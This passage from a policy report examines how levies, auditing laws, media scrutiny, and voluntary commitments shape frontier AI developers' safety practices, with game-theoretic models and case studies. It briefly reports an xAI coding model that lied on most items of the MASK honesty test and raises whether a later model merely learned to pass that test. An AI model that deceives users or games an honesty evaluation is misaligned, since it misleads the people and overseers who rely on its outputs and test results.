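Developers can't opt out of taxes, but a tax-funded government institute depends on ministers for money and may hesitate to embarrass a company the ministers want to attract. A compulsory levy paid into an independent fund would make the companies that create the risk pay, without letting any of them reward a lenient evaluator or stop paying a strict one.

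### What the law requires

A levy doesn't give evaluators access to developers, so laws also have to cover that. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants legislation that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. American states have so far required only part of this.

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). These are compliance audits, which check whether a developer has met its legal duties rather than search a new model for unknown dangers. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company followed all of its safety procedures even if the procedures were inadequate.

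California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private groups that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would also use verification organisations. Australia announced in November that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft.

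Ball (2025) argues for several such organisations in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his proposal, developers would volunteer for oversight and in return gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition would show which methods work and keep costs down, while one central regulator might adapt too slowly. Having several monitors would also reduce the danger that a single monitor's mistake misleads everyone.

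The organisations may compete to be lenient, since developers are their customers. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would supervise the organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom developed the idea of verification organisations, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But Gujarat's auditors also reported to a government regulator, and most still understated pollution while the plants could choose their auditors. A state could license several organisations and let them compete on quality, but assign them to developers at random.

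## Does better information change what developers do?

A developer can read an honest report that its model is dangerous and release the model anyway. The report will usually change the developer's decision only if ignoring it would harm the company, for example by driving away customers, staff or investors, or by leading to a fine. Economists and computer scientists have modelled some of these pressures, and several episodes since 2023 show how developers have responded to them.

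### If customers read the reports

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI developers, their customers and two news outlets. Each developer sells either a safe product or an unsafe one that costs less to make. A customer loses more from an unsafe product than she gains from a safe one, but she can't tell them apart. She can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow an outlet's advice. One outlet investigates, charges for its reports and is right with probability q, while the other is free and guesses. Over many rounds, customers and developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

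Suppose that all customers follow the outlet that investigates. Write b for what a developer earns when a customer adopts its product, and c for the added cost of safety. A safe developer gets a good report with probability q, so it earns q × b − c on average. An unsafe developer gets a good report only by mistake, so it earns (1 − q) × b. Safe development therefore pays if

(2q − 1) × b > c.

If adoption is worth $10 million and the reports are right 90 percent of the time, a developer would spend up to $8 million on safety. If they are right 60 percent of the time, it would spend up to $2 million. Mistaken reports reduce the incentive in two ways, because safe developers lose customers and unsafe ones gain them.

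The outlet also needs readers. Suppose that a safe product is worth 1 to a customer, an unsafe one costs her 2, and reports that are right 90 percent of the time cost 0.1. How well she does on average depends on how many developers are safe:

| Share of developers that are safe | She adopts nothing | She adopts everything | She pays for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −1.40 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
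| 80% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Compared with adopting everything, the reports save her 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average when the developer is unsafe. When it is safe, they cost her 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because the outlet wrongly warns her off one safe product in ten. If s is the share of developers that are safe, the reports are worth their price only while

1.8 × (1 − s) − 0.1 × s > 0.1,

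which stops being true when s reaches about 89 percent.

Monitoring can therefore reduce the incentive to monitor. Customers who read reports on developers make developers safer, but once nearly nine in ten developers are safe, a reader does better by cancelling her subscription and trusting every developer. She then free-rides on the remaining readers, who still give developers a reason to be careful. With the same payoffs, if safety costs a quarter of what adoption is worth, about 31 percent of customers have to keep reading for developers to stay safe. If fewer do, unsafe development becomes profitable again, bad products spread, and customers go back to the reports. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find cycles of this kind in their simulations.

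Too little trust can do more lasting damage, because a developer that nobody trusts gains nothing by being safe. When fewer than about 27 percent of developers are safe, a customer does best to adopt nothing. In one simulation, a population in which half of the developers started out safe kept cycling, while one that started at 45 percent ended up with only unsafe products, which nobody adopted. Of the roughly 1.2 million starting points in the paper, 38.6 percent led to this outcome. The starting points were evenly spaced rather than realistic, so this figure isn't a forecast. In another version, where players sometimes try something at random, populations consistently escaped this outcome.

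The model covers only harm to the customer. If most of the victims would be people who never used the product, accurate reports would give the developer little reason to change unless customers cared about those people.

### Reporting on developers or on regulators

Somebody also has to pay for the investigations. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators to a similar model and treat journalists and other commentators as self-interested. A commentator who investigates pays k and is always right. One who guesses is wrong with probability p. Being right earns a reputation worth r, and being wrong costs d. If users follow the advice, investigating is better than guessing when

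p × (r + d) > k.

If a guess is wrong half the time, and r and d are each worth $50,000, a commentator would spend up to $50,000 on an investigation. If nobody follows the commentator's advice, even a cheap investigation is a waste of money. Journalists may therefore lose interest in AI safety at the same time as their readers, when most products seem safe.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they expose unsafe developers, those developers sell nothing, so developers profit from being safe whenever adoption is worth more than safety costs. But under the paper's payoffs, the regulator also has a reason to do nothing and free-ride on the commentators. Users already avoid unsafe products, so a regulator that inspects developers bears the cost and gains nothing from it.

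If commentators expose lax regulators instead, users adopt AI only where the regulator is effective. In the model, regulators benefit when people adopt AI, so this gives them a reason to do their job. But developers will still sell unsafe products unless the fine is larger than the cost of safety. California's SB 53 is a weak deterrent by this standard, because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Even if journalists got California to enforce it strictly, a developer could save money by breaking the rules whenever compliance cost more than the fine.

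### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of reporting that changed a frontier developer's behaviour is OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements. Departing employees risked losing their equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Vox's first story, on 17 May 2024, revealed this and reported that employees were also forbidden to say that the agreement existed. The next day Sam Altman called the equity provision a mistake and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar terms. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce the promises.

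Altman also said OpenAI had been revising its exit paperwork for about a month before the story. If so, people who left later might have got better terms anyway. But the company did not release people from agreements they had already signed until after the story, and the speed of its response is hard to explain without the publicity.

Staff were probably the main source of pressure. Every employee would eventually leave, and equity is a large part of pay at AI companies. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had also resigned that week, so the company had a particular reason to reassure those who remained. Customers had little at stake, and there is no sign that many left. OpenAI also gave up very little if, as it said, it had never used the threat.

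Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention two similar cases. Google corrected its AI search answers in 2024 after one of them recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. In 2019, after *The Guardian* reported that contractors had been listening to recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, Apple began asking customers for permission before reviewing them. In all three cases, the problem was easy to understand, the company could fix it at little cost, and the people it affected could take their work or business elsewhere. A gap in a test for biological weapons meets none of these conditions.

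### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

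In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions, answered from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology's capabilities and limits.

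As with other grades based on published material, a score can be low just because a company published little, and most of the commitments did not require publication. High scores can also be misleading, because the fourteen companies that got full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound included several that made no models that produce either.

The study can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this also helps to sell the models. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for flaws before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised to do this kind of testing. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already closer to meeting the commitments.

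Direct contact with government may explain one of the changes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They could not have signed such an agreement when they made their promises, because the institute did not exist yet. Wang and colleagues' scores certainly played no part, since they were published later. A better test would be to require companies to report, some months after a promise, what they had changed because of it. Wang and colleagues recommend such reports.

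### Promises made in Seoul

The next set of promises was easier to check because it had a deadline. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which required each to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

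When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B−, to Anthropic. Even the frameworks that companies had published set vague thresholds.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These were ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later. IBM and Samsung, both original signatories, had published related documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four original signatories with neither a framework nor a related document: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

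Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they made the promise, so it can't have caused those. It probably did cause some of the others, such as Meta's and Amazon's, which were published within about a week of the deadline. Neither company had been graded yet, so grades can't have prompted them, though they may have expected someone to check. The grades seem to have had less effect than the promise. The Midas Project criticised Mistral and other companies by name in February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave Mistral's frameworks an F in July 2026.

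It is harder to judge whether publicity changed what xAI did. The company met the February deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and set itself a new deadline of 10 May. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported, citing the Midas Project, that xAI had missed that deadline too. xAI published a fuller version in August. The bad publicity may have helped, but a few weeks earlier xAI had also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a framework, so a legal explanation is at least as plausible.

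The new framework also didn't stop xAI from releasing a model that exceeded its limits. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, the framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. AI Lab Watch noticed, and the press covered the release in articles such as Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI made the model more honest or only better at the test.

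In two disputes in February 2026, OpenAI and Google answered their critics, but no independent body could decide who was right before people started using the models. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking but did not clearly apply all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk tests. When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson first said that the tests of an earlier model still applied, then that Google had done additional tests. A week later, Google published documentation for a new model, which Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been using all along.

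### Three editions of a transparency index

Wan and colleagues' transparency index offers better evidence than these single episodes, because its team went back to many of the same companies. The averages alone can't show its effect, because the team changed its methods:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | How the team got its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Searched public documents and let companies object |
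| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Asked companies to report on the same 100 questions |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Asked new and often harder questions; researched six companies itself |

The rise in 2024 is the strongest evidence that the index changed what developers disclosed. Wan and colleagues report that companies, in reports they prepared for the index, made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Most would have had little reason to publish those answers then if nobody had asked. However, many of the disclosures were easy to make, such as several companies' statements that they had not paid people to create training data.

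Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent in 2024. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Harder questions explain some of the decline. Companies may also have learned that a poor score did them little harm, which would fit the model in which readers stop paying attention.

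Companies have also responded to the same publicity in opposite ways. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mainly reflects how much each company cares about it rather than shared pressure. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very bad score but gain nothing from a very good one.

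Customers may explain part of the difference. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably better, with IBM getting 95. On questions about data, computing power and other inputs, they averaged about five times as many points as the rest. A bank that buys an AI system may face lawsuits over where its training data came from, so it has a reason to ask, which someone who uses a free chatbot seldom has. But only four of the companies sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, scored much lower than the other three.

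An index can also influence developers through people who aren't their customers, such as campaigners and lawmakers. Wan and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of a similar ranking of internet and telecommunications companies, based on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. Kogen found that the ranking gave campaigners simple, newsworthy facts to use. Wan and colleagues also say that the first edition of their index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in Congress. If so, the index may eventually lead companies to disclose more by informing lawmakers than by embarrassing the companies directly.

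### When competitors matter more than critics

Publicity has not stopped developers from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Of the eight companies it had also graded the previous winter, one had improved, three had stayed the same and four had got worse.

The most instructive case is Anthropic. Until February 2026, its framework committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic then dropped this commitment, although it must have known that watchdogs would notice. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024, for the same reason, that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. If Anthropic's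 investors did influence the decision, they opposed what its critics wanted.

The law can also weaken promises. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises more takes a greater legal risk. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework to comply with it, leaving the detailed promises in a document that was not legally binding. Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would remove much of the incentive to promise less.

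Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, gave another reason for dropping the pause. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. If a test result can halt a company's main product, the people running the test have a strong reason not to find those capabilities. A strict promise can therefore make a developer's own reports less reliable, unless somebody else does the testing.
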